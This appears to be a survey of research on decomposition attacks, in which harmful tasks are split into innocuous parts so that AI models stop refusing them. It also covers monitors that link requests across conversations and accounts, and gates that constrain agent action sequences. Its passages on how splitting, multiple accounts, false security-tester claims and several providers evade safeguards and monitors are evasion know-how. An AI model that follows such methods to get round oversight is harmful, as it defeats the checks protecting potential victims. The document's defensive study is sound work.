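Suppose a harmful task can be done only by someone who has three answers, A, B and C, and honest people also ask for each of them in ordinary work. Ana needs A and B for her job, and Ben needs B and C for his.

We can treat each answer as a yes-or-no attribute of the person who receives it, much like the three properties in Meta's Rule of Two. If Ana also gets C, as Ben does, she has all the answers, so the safe set fails the swap test.

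A filter that evaluates each request alone must either allow C for everyone or block it for everyone. Blocking it stops the harmful task but also denies C to every honest person who needs it. A more accurate filter would not help, because an attacker's request for C may be word for word the same as Ben's.

A joint rule would refuse only the request that completes a harmful set. To apply it, a service needs to know which requests come from the same person or from people who share the answers. Its records show only which account made each request, and one person may have several accounts or a whole company may share one.

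Even a perfect record of groups would leave hard cases. Security testers may need every part of a break-in because their clients have hired them to attempt one, so a rule for them must also depend on authorisation.

### A benchmark of covert misuse

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) measures how much an attacker gains by dividing a task. The assumed attacker has a weak model without safeguards, running on their own computer, and access to a strong model that refuses harmful requests. The gain, called misuse uplift, is the share of harmful tasks the attacker completes with the strong model's help minus the share the weak model completes alone.

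Most existing tests could not measure this. Either weak models could already answer the questions, or strong models did not refuse them. Brown and colleagues therefore had a language model write 4,800 candidate questions and kept those that met three conditions:

- Several strong models willing to answer agreed on the answer, which left 4,042 questions.
- A safety-trained model refused the question, which left 1,227.
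- Weak models usually got it wrong, which left 50 multiple-choice questions about biology.

The table shows the share of these questions answered correctly when the strong model received each question directly and when it received only parts.

| Strong model | Asked directly | Asked in parts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 65.6% |
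| o3 | 31.3% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 82.0% |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 81.2% |

A refusal counts as a wrong answer, so GPT-5's 1.3% is far below what guessing would score. The weak model, which did about as well as guessing, is a fairer baseline. With only 50 questions, differences of a few points between models mean little, but dividing the questions clearly helped most with the models that refused most. On similar questions that a strong model would answer directly, dividing lowered accuracy. The gain therefore came from avoiding refusals, not from breaking a hard problem into easier steps. The gain was smaller on a set of 15 cybersecurity questions, which models refused less often.

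Llama Guard, a model trained to label unsafe text, had trouble detecting the parts of split harmful tasks when it filtered requests one at a time. Given a random harmful request and a random harmless one, it scored the harmful one higher 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Training it on examples of this attack raised the figure to 76%. The same training raised the figure for jailbreaks, which try to persuade a model to answer a harmful question whole, from 71% to 89%.

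### DecompBench

The 2025 benchmark tested answers to questions, while *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested agents acting in a simulated company with a database, file storage, a chat system and a site for shared code. Its benchmark, DecompBench, has 253 harmful tasks, nearly half of which involve financial crime or tampering with audit records. A language model divided each task into three to nine parts, six on average.

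To check that the parts looked harmless, Kothamasu and colleagues gave each of the 1,522 parts in isolation to three guard models. The guards labelled between 96.5% and 97.3% of the parts benign, and a human reviewer agreed with each guard on at least 94% of the 150 parts they reviewed. Each guard flagged between 40 and 55 parts, so no single guard would have stopped a part in more than about a fifth of the tasks. The checks did not measure how often honest users make the same requests.

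The researchers then gave each task to seven agents, once whole and once in parts. They cleared the conversation after every part, so only changes to the company's files and systems carried over. A task counts as refused if the agent refused any part, and as completed only if the final result passed every check.

| Agent's model | Refused, whole | Refused, in parts | Completed, whole | Completed, in parts |
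|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4% | 14.6% | 0% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.7% | 16.6% | 0% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5 | 92.9% | 9.1% | 0% | 64.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 6.2% | 0% | 68.1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7% | 5.5% | 2.8% | 53.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3% | 5.7% | 0% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.9% | 1.8% | 15.7% | 32.0% |

Kothamasu and colleagues conclude that the models' safety training depends on the model seeing the whole task. The result may reflect missing information more than weak training, since an agent that starts each part with an empty conversation has little chance of recognising the larger task. Even an agent with perfect judgement would carry out the parts if they really are harmless in isolation.

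Most divided tasks that failed did so because the agent made a mistake, such as misusing a database command. Refusals accounted for 3% to 32% of the failures. A small Llama model without safeguards refused none of the undivided tasks but also completed none, so an attacker would have needed a more capable agent.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign that Anthropic discovered in mid-September 2025. A Chinese state-sponsored group was using Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and a handful of the intrusions succeeded. The group's software divided the attacks into technical jobs, such as scanning systems, testing passwords and sorting stolen data, and gave them to separate Claude agents. Each job looked legitimate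 by itself. According to Anthropic, the agents did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

Besides dividing the task, the operators claimed to work for security firms and told Claude that it was helping with defensive tests. The case shows that attackers divide tasks in practice, but it doesn't show how much the division contributed to the attack.

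Anthropic eventually detected the activity because it was sustained. At the peak, the group sent thousands of requests, several per second. Over the ten days after detection, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It then improved its cyberattack classifiers and began developing ways to detect autonomous attacks earlier and to investigate large distributed operations. Anthropic does not state how many accounts the group used or how many honest customers its detectors flag.

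### Remembering one conversation

If all the parts of a harmful task arrive in one conversation, a monitor only has to reread that conversation. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compared monitors on simulated conversations between users and agents. Each monitor was a language model that scored messages for suspicion and was allowed to flag at most 10% of harmless conversations. The paper also measured whether flags were well timed, meaning that they fell between the agent's first harmful step and the moment it completed the whole task.

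| What the monitor judges | Divided tasks flagged | Flagged at the right time |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message alone | 78.4% | 33.4% |
| The whole conversation, for the purpose of the requests together | 95.6% | 16.6% |
| The whole conversation, for the agent's latest action | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| Excerpts that another step selects from the conversation | 93.2% | 49.5% |

Giving the monitor memory raised detection by 15 to 17 points. But a monitor without memory already flagged 78% of the tasks, so many of the agent's messages must have revealed the harm by themselves. Parts of a task that looked more like legitimate work would presumably be harder to catch.

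Most of the badly timed flags came too early. An early flag still prevents the harm, and 20 of 21 sampled conversations with early flags already contained something harmful. A bigger problem is that the monitors often flagged conversations where the agent was about to refuse anyway. On most models, the monitors that judge actions flagged 28% to 48% of the conversations where the agent refused at the first harmful step.

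Pramod and colleagues also tested the prompts from Chen and colleagues' 2025 sequential monitor, which evaluates the user's requests and the tools' outputs. One version flagged 94% of the divided tasks. On prompt injection, however, its lowest false-alarm rate was 86%, because the hostile text appears in the conversation whether or not the agent obeys it.

The main drawback is the extra computation. In a 50-message conversation, a monitor that rereads the conversation so far after each new message processes 1 + 2 + ... + 50 = 1,275 messages, instead of the 50 it would process by reading each message once.

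### Remembering one account

A new conversation clears that memory, so the next step is to keep a record for each account. Brown and colleagues tested one in their 2025 benchmark. A filter scores each request, and the service keeps the 30 most suspicious for each account. A language model then reads those 30 together and judges the account. Keeping the most suspicious requests works better than keeping the most recent, because new requests on a busy account soon push old ones out of a fixed window.

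With Llama-3-70B as the judge, the record raised the chance of ranking a harmful account or request above a harmless one from 71% to 86%. With the smaller Llama Guard, even after training on the attack, the chance rose only from 76% to 79%. Accounts with a low share of harmful requests were harder to identify, and false alarms rose. The researchers built each artificial account by sampling up to 400 requests from a collection.

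This record adds little overhead, requiring only 30 stored requests per account and one more model call per new request. It depends on each person using only one account. Brown and colleagues suggest that providers could use stronger identity or payment checks, as banks do, to make extra accounts harder to obtain.

### Linking accounts

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that compares requests from different accounts. An ordinary monitor first scores how suspicious each request is. The system then represents the request's meaning as a list of numbers, which it uses to cluster the request with similar ones from any account. If a cluster collects enough moderately suspicious requests, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together and decides whether they belong to one attack.

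The researchers hid simulated attacks, each spread over many accounts, among harmless records of coding and web browsing. The table compares the new monitor with one that checks each conversation separately.

| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Each conversation alone | 75.0% | 2.7% |
| 10 | Clusters across accounts | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.4% to 3.1% |
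| 100 | Each conversation alone | 55% | 1.5% |
| 100 | Clusters across accounts | 65.8% | 1.5% |

An attack counts as caught if the monitor refuses any of its requests, but one refusal may not be enough to stop the attack. About 99% of requests took hardly any longer than with the ordinary monitor, because the system rarely needs the second language model. Both monitors did worse when harmless traffic increased tenfold, and a real service may have far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one.

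*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) ignores which account a request comes from. It learns from examples to place requests that serve the same harmful aim close together, even if they concern different subjects. A second model recognises ordinary requests that merely share a topic. TwinGate interrupted about 77% of harmful tasks while blocking fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. On average, it first intervened around the third request, after the attacker had received one or two answers.

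A user's risk of a false alarm grows with the number of requests they send. At a false-alarm rate of 0.2% per request, someone who sent 100 requests would have an 18% chance of at least one wrongful refusal if mistakes were independent. TwinGate also needs a lot of memory. It can process 1,700 requests a second on four graphics processors, but one processor can store only about 6 million requests, which would take about an hour to arrive at full speed. Merging similar old requests into one entry makes the storage last longer.

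### When nobody can tell who combines the answers

Four months later, some of the same researchers studied attackers whose accounts a service cannot connect. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reported much worse results for TwinGate and every other defence they tried.

Suppose three new accounts ask for A, B and C. They could belong to three strangers with honest purposes or to one attacker. The service's records are identical in both cases, so any rule based on those records must treat both cases alike. Reading the requests more intelligently cannot help, because they don't show who will combine the answers after they leave the service.

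Sun and colleagues calculate the price of protection in this situation. Suppose that for every attack, honest users ask for A 40 times, for B 25 times and for C 10 times, and that nothing distinguishes their requests from the attacker's. Refusing C is the cheapest way to stop the attack, and it costs 10 honest refusals. Refusing C half the time stops half the attacks and costs 5. In general, if d is the number of honest requests for the rarest part and the service accepts B honest refusals per attack, the lowest possible success rate for the attacker is

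1 − B/d, or zero if B is at least d.

This formula assumes that the attacker attempts each part only once. If the attacker can retry after a refusal, the trade-off gets worse.

The researchers tested ten policies on 91 programming tasks split into 365 parts, along with 11,393 honest requests for the same parts. A policy could refuse at most 1% of those honest requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. In the main test, the best policy within both limits stopped 2.4% of attacks. TwinGate and a version of the cluster monitor, both adapted to the test, stopped none. The earlier studies had mostly used harmless traffic on other subjects, whereas here honest users asked for exactly what the attacker needed. That difference probably explains much of the gap between the earlier results and these.

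Two idealised policies show what information was missing. The first had exact information about which part of a harmful task each request supplied, and it kept a single record for the whole service. It stopped every attack but refused 22.3% of the honest requests for those parts. The second also had information about who would combine the answers, and it stopped every attack without refusing any honest request.

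A refusal rate of 22.3% may be less of a problem than it appears. If requests for sensitive parts make up 1% of honest traffic and the service refuses nothing else, it refuses about 0.2% of honest traffic. But those refusals would affect a small group, such as security engineers, who might find the service useless. Sun and colleagues created the traffic themselves, so their results do not show how often honest and harmful requests overlap in practice.

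### Several providers

An attacker can also send A to one company's model, B to another's and C to a third's. Each company then has a record of only one harmless request, and linking all its own accounts would not reveal the other two. In its account of the espionage campaign, Anthropic acknowledges that it could observe only the use of Claude. Some of the work may not pass through any provider. In the 2025 benchmark, the attacker uses a model on a private computer to divide the task and combine the answers.

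To apply a joint rule, the companies would have to pool either their customers' identities or the content of those customers' requests. Anthropic shared information with industry partners after it discovered the campaign, and it calls for companies to share more information about threats. Sharing information about a confirmed attacker is much easier than pooling everyone's requests in advance, but it helps only after someone has noticed the attack. None of the monitoring studies above measured detection across several providers.

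### Most flagged accounts would be honest

Malicious accounts are rare, so even a good monitor's flags are hard to act on. Suppose a service has a million accounts, 100 of them malicious. Its monitor detects 90% of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones.

| | Accounts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 100 | 90 |
| Honest | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,089 |

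Only about 1 flagged account in 112 is malicious. If the service banned every flagged account, it would ban 111 honest customers for each attacker. Reviewing all the flagged accounts by hand, at five minutes each, would take about 840 hours. For half of the flagged accounts to be malicious, the monitor could wrongly flag only about 1 honest account in 11,000.

A second check helps if its mistakes are independent of the monitor's. With the same error rates, it would leave 81 malicious accounts and about 100 honest ones flagged. Two models that read the same requests are likely to make some of the same mistakes, so the second check should use other evidence, such as payment details or proof that a customer is a security tester.

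### The privacy objection

Linking requests requires keeping records of what people ask and comparing them across users, nearly all of whom have done nothing wrong. Pramod and colleagues call a monitor a form of surveillance and warn that false alarms can send innocent conversations to human reviewers. TwinGate's designers acknowledge that storing users' data indefinitely would violate privacy principles.

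One reply is to store less. The account record in the 2025 benchmark keeps 30 requests and can discard the rest. TwinGate merges similar entries, and it worked almost as well when it was limited to one entry for every four requests. TwinGate stores numbers instead of text, but those numbers still represent what people asked, and the service has to process every request to produce them.

Another reply is to limit how much is examined, as Brown and colleagues' cluster monitor does by passing only a small share of requests to its second model. An honest person's request can still end up in a suspicious cluster because it resembles an attacker's, and that person has no way to know this or object to it.

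Sun and colleagues mention privacy-protecting credentials, which could prove that a customer has only one account without revealing the customer's name. This would make it harder to spread a task over many accounts. However, the service would still have to monitor each account, and people who could not get a credential would lose access. A service could also reserve its most sensitive help for customers with specific authorisation. It would then have less reason to monitor everyone else, but authorised customers would have to give up their anonymity.

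## What joint rules for agents can express and what they cost

A company that runs its own agents can send every action through one gate that keeps a single record, so it doesn't have to guess who will combine their actions. It still has to choose what kind of joint rule the gate applies. A more expressive rule can separate safe actions from unsafe ones that a simpler rule treats alike, but it may be harder to write correctly and take longer to apply.

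### Lists of forbidden combinations

The simplest joint rule bans a combination. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) adds a list of such bans to an ordinary box. An agent's scope has four parts: R, the resources it may use; A, the types of action it may take; D, the classes of data it may handle; and X, a list of pairs of action types that may not both occur in one session. The first three form the box R × A × D. To enforce X, the gate records which types of action the agent has taken in the session and refuses any action that would complete a banned pair. If X contains the pair "read a document, send something outside the company", the agent may do either in a session but not both.

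Delegation from one agent to another can never widen what an agent may do, because the gate permits only the resources, action types and data classes that both agents' scopes allow, and it applies the bans from both.

Muruaga proves a soundness theorem for the bans. Suppose each outcome the company wants to prevent requires at least one particular pair of action types, and X contains such a pair for every outcome. Then no sequence of actions that the gate allows can produce any of those outcomes. To produce one, the agent would have to take both actions in a banned pair, and the gate would refuse the second because it had already recorded the first.

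The proof is short because the theorem's conditions do most of the work:

- The list must be complete. A missing pair leaves its outcome unprotected.
- The gate must admit one action at a time. If two agents request the two halves of a pair at the same moment, the gate could check both against a record that contains neither.
- The list must stay fixed during the session.

When a user asks an agent to read a report and email it to a client, the agent needs a pair of actions that the joint rules ban. Muruaga allows the declared task to lift such a ban before the session starts, but the theorem then no longer covers outcomes that depend on that pair.

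One test used InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 attacks on agents with tools. With a complete list of banned combinations, the gate blocked all 544 attacks that tried to steal data. With one pair removed from the list, 39.9% of them succeeded. The other 510 attacks did harm directly, often with a single action, and 60.4% of them succeeded even against the complete list. A ban on combinations cannot stop those attacks, and Muruaga leaves separate tools to check amounts, recipients and other details.

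A second test assumed the attacker fully controlled the model. In 609 AgentDojo runs, the test program inserted the attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate one. The gate stopped every attack that sent data or money out; without it, these attacks succeeded 75% to 100% of the time, depending on the setting and the tool. The success rate of attacks that altered records fell from 90.5% to 12.1%, mostly because of a separate check on whether each action fits the user's declared task. Of the 18 attacks that still succeeded, 14 used a type of action the task needed. The other four deleted files, which was possible because the list did not include "read, delete".

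The gate's checks are fast. On an idle laptop, 99% of decisions took no more than 0.24 milliseconds, not counting the model or the network. The larger drawback is that agents finish less legitimate work. Across 949 AgentDojo runs, the task completion rate fell by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person could approve risky actions, and by 13.9 points when the gate refused all of those actions.

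Some of that loss may arise because a ban on a pair of actions ignores their order. The ban stops an agent from opening a confidential file after sending an email, even though the email cannot contain the file. Muruaga's program also accepts ordered bans on three or more actions. One of these stops an agent that reads a document, copies it into another file and then sends that file to a colleague, a sequence that contains no banned pair.

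### How the list grows

Fifty types of action form 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs and 50 × 49 × 48 / 6 = 19,600 triples. If the order of the three actions matters, there are six times as many triples.

| Action types | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 28 | 56 |
| 32 | 496 | 4,960 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 19,600 |

Most combinations are harmless. In Muruaga's tests, three to nine banned pairs and at most eight longer sequences were enough for each setting. But a company that wants to be sure it has missed nothing has to check every combination. At one minute each, 1,225 pairs would take about 20 hours and 19,600 triples about 330 hours.

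Muruaga shortens the job of listing banned combinations by working backwards. Whoever writes the list starts with each outcome to prevent, then finds the shortest sequence of actions that produces it. This covers only the outcomes that somebody thought of. Grouping tools into types also shortens the job. Muruaga sorted the 32 tools in AgentDojo's office setting into eight types, which left 28 pairs to consider instead of 496. However, one wrong label can let a banned combination through. On another benchmark, 60 of 200 stealthy attacks succeeded because the test labelled two data-export tools "write" instead of "send externally".

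### Rules about order, checked as the model writes

Many company policies require a combination instead of banning one. A shop's agent may have to identify a customer before it opens an order, and the order must belong to that customer. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present a system called Agent-C that enforces rules of this kind. Slightly simplified, this one is:

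before get_order(o): find_user(email) returned u, and o belongs to u

A list of banned pairs cannot express this, because whether the two actions are acceptable together depends on their order and on whether they concern the same customer. The temporal logic used to check bank payments could express most of it. Agent-C differs mainly in that it checks a tool call while the language model is still writing it. The model writes the call piece by piece, choosing each piece from a set of probabilities. As it writes, Agent-C translates the rules, the record and the unfinished call into a logical formula and uses a solver to determine whether the call complies. If it doesn't, Agent-C goes back and makes the model choose again, with the rejected text now less likely. Some providers don't reveal all of a model's probabilities, so with their models Agent-C has to regenerate the whole call.

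The agent therefore ends up with a permitted call more often than with a bare refusal. Like the masks that keep robot motors within a shared limit, this approach requires extra computation. Each check needs a solver query, and each violation leads to more generated text.

On customer-service tasks, Agent-C raised compliance from 77.4% to 100% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% with GPT-5. A gate that always enforces its rules should score 100% on them, so these scores show compliance with the shop's policy only if the rules match it. The refund rule may be too loose. The policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card, but the rule accepts any payment method whose name contains "gift_card". Unless the refund tool checks who owns the card, the rule would allow a refund to a stranger's gift card.

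### Amazon's temporal policies

In August 2026, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, added rules that depend on an agent's earlier actions to AgentCore, its commercial service for running agents. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* gives the example of an agent that looks up a customer's account and then transfers money to a different one. One of AWS's sample rules prevents this by allowing a transfer only to an account that a balance lookup has returned within the past hour. This helps only if the lookup is itself restricted, because a hijacked agent that can look up any account could look up the attacker's first.

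According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, a rule can require that an event happened within a certain time or that a condition has held since some event. It can also count events or add up their amounts, so the same language can express approvals, ordering and running budgets. Each set of rules may contain at most 25 temporal policies, each with at most three of these operators. No rule can look back more than 24 hours, so the rules cannot enforce a monthly budget.

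The theorem about banned pairs requires a fixed list and one admission at a time, and both conditions matter here too. If an administrator adds or changes a temporal policy, AWS ends the sessions in progress because their records no longer match the rules. Simultaneous requests can get past a limit on a running total, as they can with payment cards. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes three transfers of $2,000 that arrive together under a cap of $5,000. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three, but changing one word makes it add up requests instead, so it refuses the third.

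Each record also covers only one session, and the caller supplies the session's identifier. A new identifier starts a new count, so an agent that could choose the identifier could reset its budget at will. Muruaga's gate has the same gap, so it allows an agent to read a document in one session and send it in the next.

### Rules that follow data through any number of steps

An order rule names the earlier actions that matter. That is difficult when a secret can pass through any number of files, summaries and agents before it leaves. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, handle this with recursive rules, which refer to themselves. Their system, FORGE, records each message, tool call and result, and which earlier events each one depends on. Two lines then define which events untrusted text may have influenced:

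tainted(e) if e is untrusted input

tainted(e) if e depends on d, and tainted(d)

The second line covers chains of any length. Without it, the policy would need one rule for text that arrives directly, another for text that passes through one step, and so on. Two similar lines track secrets, and a final rule blocks any external message that is both tainted and secret.

FORGE assumes that whatever a model writes depends on everything it has read. In one long conversation, the rules therefore behave like two flags, one for untrusted text and one for secrets. Once both are set, the agent cannot send anything outside. Recursion is more useful when several agents work together, because an agent that never received the untrusted text can continue as usual.

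Palumbo and colleagues compared two sets of rules on AgentDojo. The first labels the agent's whole context, much like the trust and sensitivity labels for coding agents. The second checks each argument of a call, including whether the user asked for the effect and where the recipient or target came from. They also tested a per-dimension limit, a tool allowlist that a language model chose for each task. In every case, the agent received the user's request again after each batch of tool results, which is a mild defence.

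| Gate | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| Allowlist of tools | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| FORGE, labels on the whole context | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |
| FORGE, rules for each argument | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |

The allowlist prevented more than three-quarters of the successful attacks and reduced performance on ordinary work by about 10 points. The rules for each argument prevented most of the rest but reduced performance by about 21 points. A company with little to lose might reasonably use the allowlist alone, although it does not prevent harm that needs only the permitted tools.

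The checks took little time. With 32 agents running at once, the median decision took 0.19 milliseconds on the server and 0.72 milliseconds as measured from the agent. The median AgentDojo run took about 6% longer with the rules for each argument, but the average run time rose by 30%, from 5.9 to 7.7 seconds, presumably because some agents kept trying after the gate refused them.

### Turning a written policy into checks

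Most companies already have their rules in ordinary prose, and translating them by hand is slow. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, have a language model do it once, before the agent starts work. The model turns each sentence into a rule that names the tools it guards and a condition from a fixed vocabulary. For example, "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" becomes:

forbid update_flights if cabin_is_basic_economy

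After that, ordinary code makes each decision in microseconds. This language is much narrower than FORGE's. People wrote its 34 conditions in advance for three kinds of customer service, and a rule that needs any other condition can't be expressed until somebody adds that condition.

NOMOS also shows how often automatic translation goes wrong. The model turned a sentence about authenticating customers at the start of a conversation into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated. This included the two tools that perform authentication, so no conversation could have proceeded. NOMOS compared the proposed rules with the list of tools and found similar defects in 37% of the rules for an airline and 13% of those for a shop. It repaired or rejected the defective rules without using another model.

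Other mistakes show up only when a rule is applied. A telephone company's policy requires agents to check that a bill is overdue before they request payment. The model turned this into a rule that bans payment requests when a bill is overdue, which is the only time they make sense. When Yu and colleagues tested the rule on old conversations, it blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in the successful conversations.

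In the airline tests, the finished rules cut the share of record-changing calls that broke the policy from 66.3% to 2.6%. The agent also made fewer record-changing calls overall, 116 instead of 353. The 66.3% figure depends on a strict reading of when customers must confirm a change, and a looser reading gives 36.8%. In the shop tests, the share fell from 30.8% to 6.9%.

On AgentDojo's banking tasks, the attack success rate fell from 46.5% to zero. The agent completed 70.8% of ordinary tasks, down from 79.2%, although with only 16 tasks the difference could be due to chance. Task completion fell much more in the Slack setting. One translated rule could never fire there because it checked a field the tool does not have. Repairing it stopped the last 15 of 105 attacks but cut completed tasks from 57.1% to 14.3%. The repaired rule requires the user to have named every target, but many Slack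 tasks involve people or pages the agent has to find by reading.

The language a policy is written in may matter less than whether the policy includes joint rules. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) expressed one policy as a logic program, as ordinary code and as instructions to a language model. All three versions handled 20 test scenarios correctly. Removing the rules about combinations and about whether a tool behaves as declared made the results much worse.

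### A model that judges the whole workflow

Some rules cover what an agent tells people as well as which tools it uses. In one telephone company's policy, the agent must check that a bill is overdue, send a payment request, tell the customer to look for it, take the payment only after the customer accepts, and confirm that the bill is paid before announcing it. A gate on tool calls cannot stop an agent from announcing the payment too early. More generally, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) prove in *POLICYGUIDE* that even a perfect checker can guarantee the right procedure only if it runs before every action that could be the first to depart from that procedure.

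PolicyGuide uses a language model to turn the policy into a graph of steps. Each time the customer writes, a second model reads the conversation so far, finds the first unfinished step for each request, and sends the agent instructions for what to do next. It can evaluate conditions that are hard to define in code, such as whether a customer's reply amounts to consent.

The tests measured the share of tasks an agent completed in all four attempts. Averaged across airline, shop and telephone customer service, this share rose from 42% to 62%. Most of the gain came from telephone support, where the share rose from 19% to 61%. More than half of the requirements in the telephone support policy depend on the order of steps, compared with fewer than 5% in the airline and shop policies. In the shop, the share rose by only two points, which could be chance.

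Using a second model to check the agent's steps was by far the most expensive method. The second model cost between $0.34 and $0.56 per task, and conversations took about 5.5 times as long. This method also gives the weakest guarantee, because the second model can misjudge a step and the agent can ignore its advice. PolicyGuide blocks the first unauthorised change after each customer message but then lets the agent retry. When Kang and colleagues forced 13 agents to repeat a blocked change immediately, all 13 changes went through. Even so, users who tried to talk the agent into forbidden changes succeeded 8.7% of the time with PolicyGuide, down from 20% without it.

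### When a gate raises task success

In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) found that adding a gate increased the number of τ²-bench airline tasks an agent completed, even though a gate can only refuse actions. The simulated airline's tools carry out any well-formed request, even one that the airline's policy forbids. In 78% of the failures, the agent left the records in a wrong state and no tool reported an error. If a gate blocks the forbidden change, the records stay correct and the agent learns that it has to do something else.

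The researchers wrote four gates in ordinary code. The most important one checks whether a customer may cancel, which depends jointly on the fare, time since booking, insurance and whether any flight has already taken place. With all four gates, GPT-4o mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. In a repeat with three times as many runs, it rose from 30.8% to 43.1%.

Other gates also raised success on τ-bench or its successor:

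| Gate | Agent's model | Tasks | Success without gate | Success with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four coded gates | GPT-5.2 | Airline | 61.2% | 71.6% |
| Agent-C | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Airline and shop | 71.8% | 75.2% |
| Agent-C | GPT-5 | Airline and shop | 66.1% | 70.6% |
| FORGE | Average of three models | Airline | 74.7% | 81.5% |
| FORGE | Average of three models | Shop | 86.3% | 87.4% |
| PolicyGuide | GPT-5.4 | Telephone support | 38.4% | 86.6% |

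These gains are consistent with the losses on AgentDojo because the benchmarks define success differently. In the customer-service tests, an agent fails if it makes a change that the policy forbids, so blocking the change can turn a failure into a success. AgentDojo measures usefulness only by whether the agent did what the user asked, so a refusal can rarely help on runs without an attack.

The gains also depend on how often the agent would have broken the rules. With FORGE, GPT-5.2's success rate on airline tasks rose from 63.0% to 77.5%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell by 1.5 points from 82.5%. The shop's tools already refuse forbidden changes, and the gates that Reddy and colleagues wrote for it made no clear difference.

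A badly written gate does harm in any setting. All 161 of the cancellation gate's refusals were correct, but only 2 of the baggage gate's 42 were, and removing the baggage gate from a larger set of gates raised the success rate. Someone therefore has to audit each rule separately, because a good overall result can hide a rule that is nearly always wrong.

### The same trade-off in program analysis

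Program analysts, who have to describe whole sets of possible values, pay for each step up in precision.

The method that needs the least computation gives each variable an interval, and together the intervals form a box. The work grows in proportion to the number of variables. Octagons add limits on pairs of variables, of the form ±x ± y ≤ c, and are named for the eight-sided shapes these limits can make in two dimensions. The work grows with the cube of the number of variables, so ten times as many variables take a thousand times as long. General polyhedra allow limits on weighted sums of any number of variables. In the worst case, the work grows exponentially, partly because many programs track a shape's corners as well as its sides, and there can be far more corners than sides.

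Suppose several departments share a budget of 1. With two departments, the octagon constraint x + y ≤ 1 expresses the rule exactly. With three, an octagon can only limit each pair to a total of 1, so if each department spends 0.5, every pair passes even though the total is 1.5. A polyhedron can include the constraint that is actually needed, x + y + z ≤ 1.

The octagon is still much better than the box. For n departments, the spending plans that satisfy every pair limit fill 2/2ⁿ of the box. With three departments, that is 1/4 of the box, and the plans within budget fill 1/6, so two-thirds of what the octagon allows is safe, compared with one-sixth for the box. With six departments, the safe share is 4.4% for the octagon and 0.14% for the box. Pair limits become less adequate as more departments share the budget, just as a list of banned pairs misses a leak that takes three steps.

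A gate that checks one action at a time avoids most of these difficulties. They return when a company wants to prove in advance that its rules can never allow a certain result, because it must consider every possible sequence of actions. AWS has tools that produce such proofs for rules about single requests. According to InfoQ, they do not work for rules about earlier actions, so AWS put those rules in a separate language.
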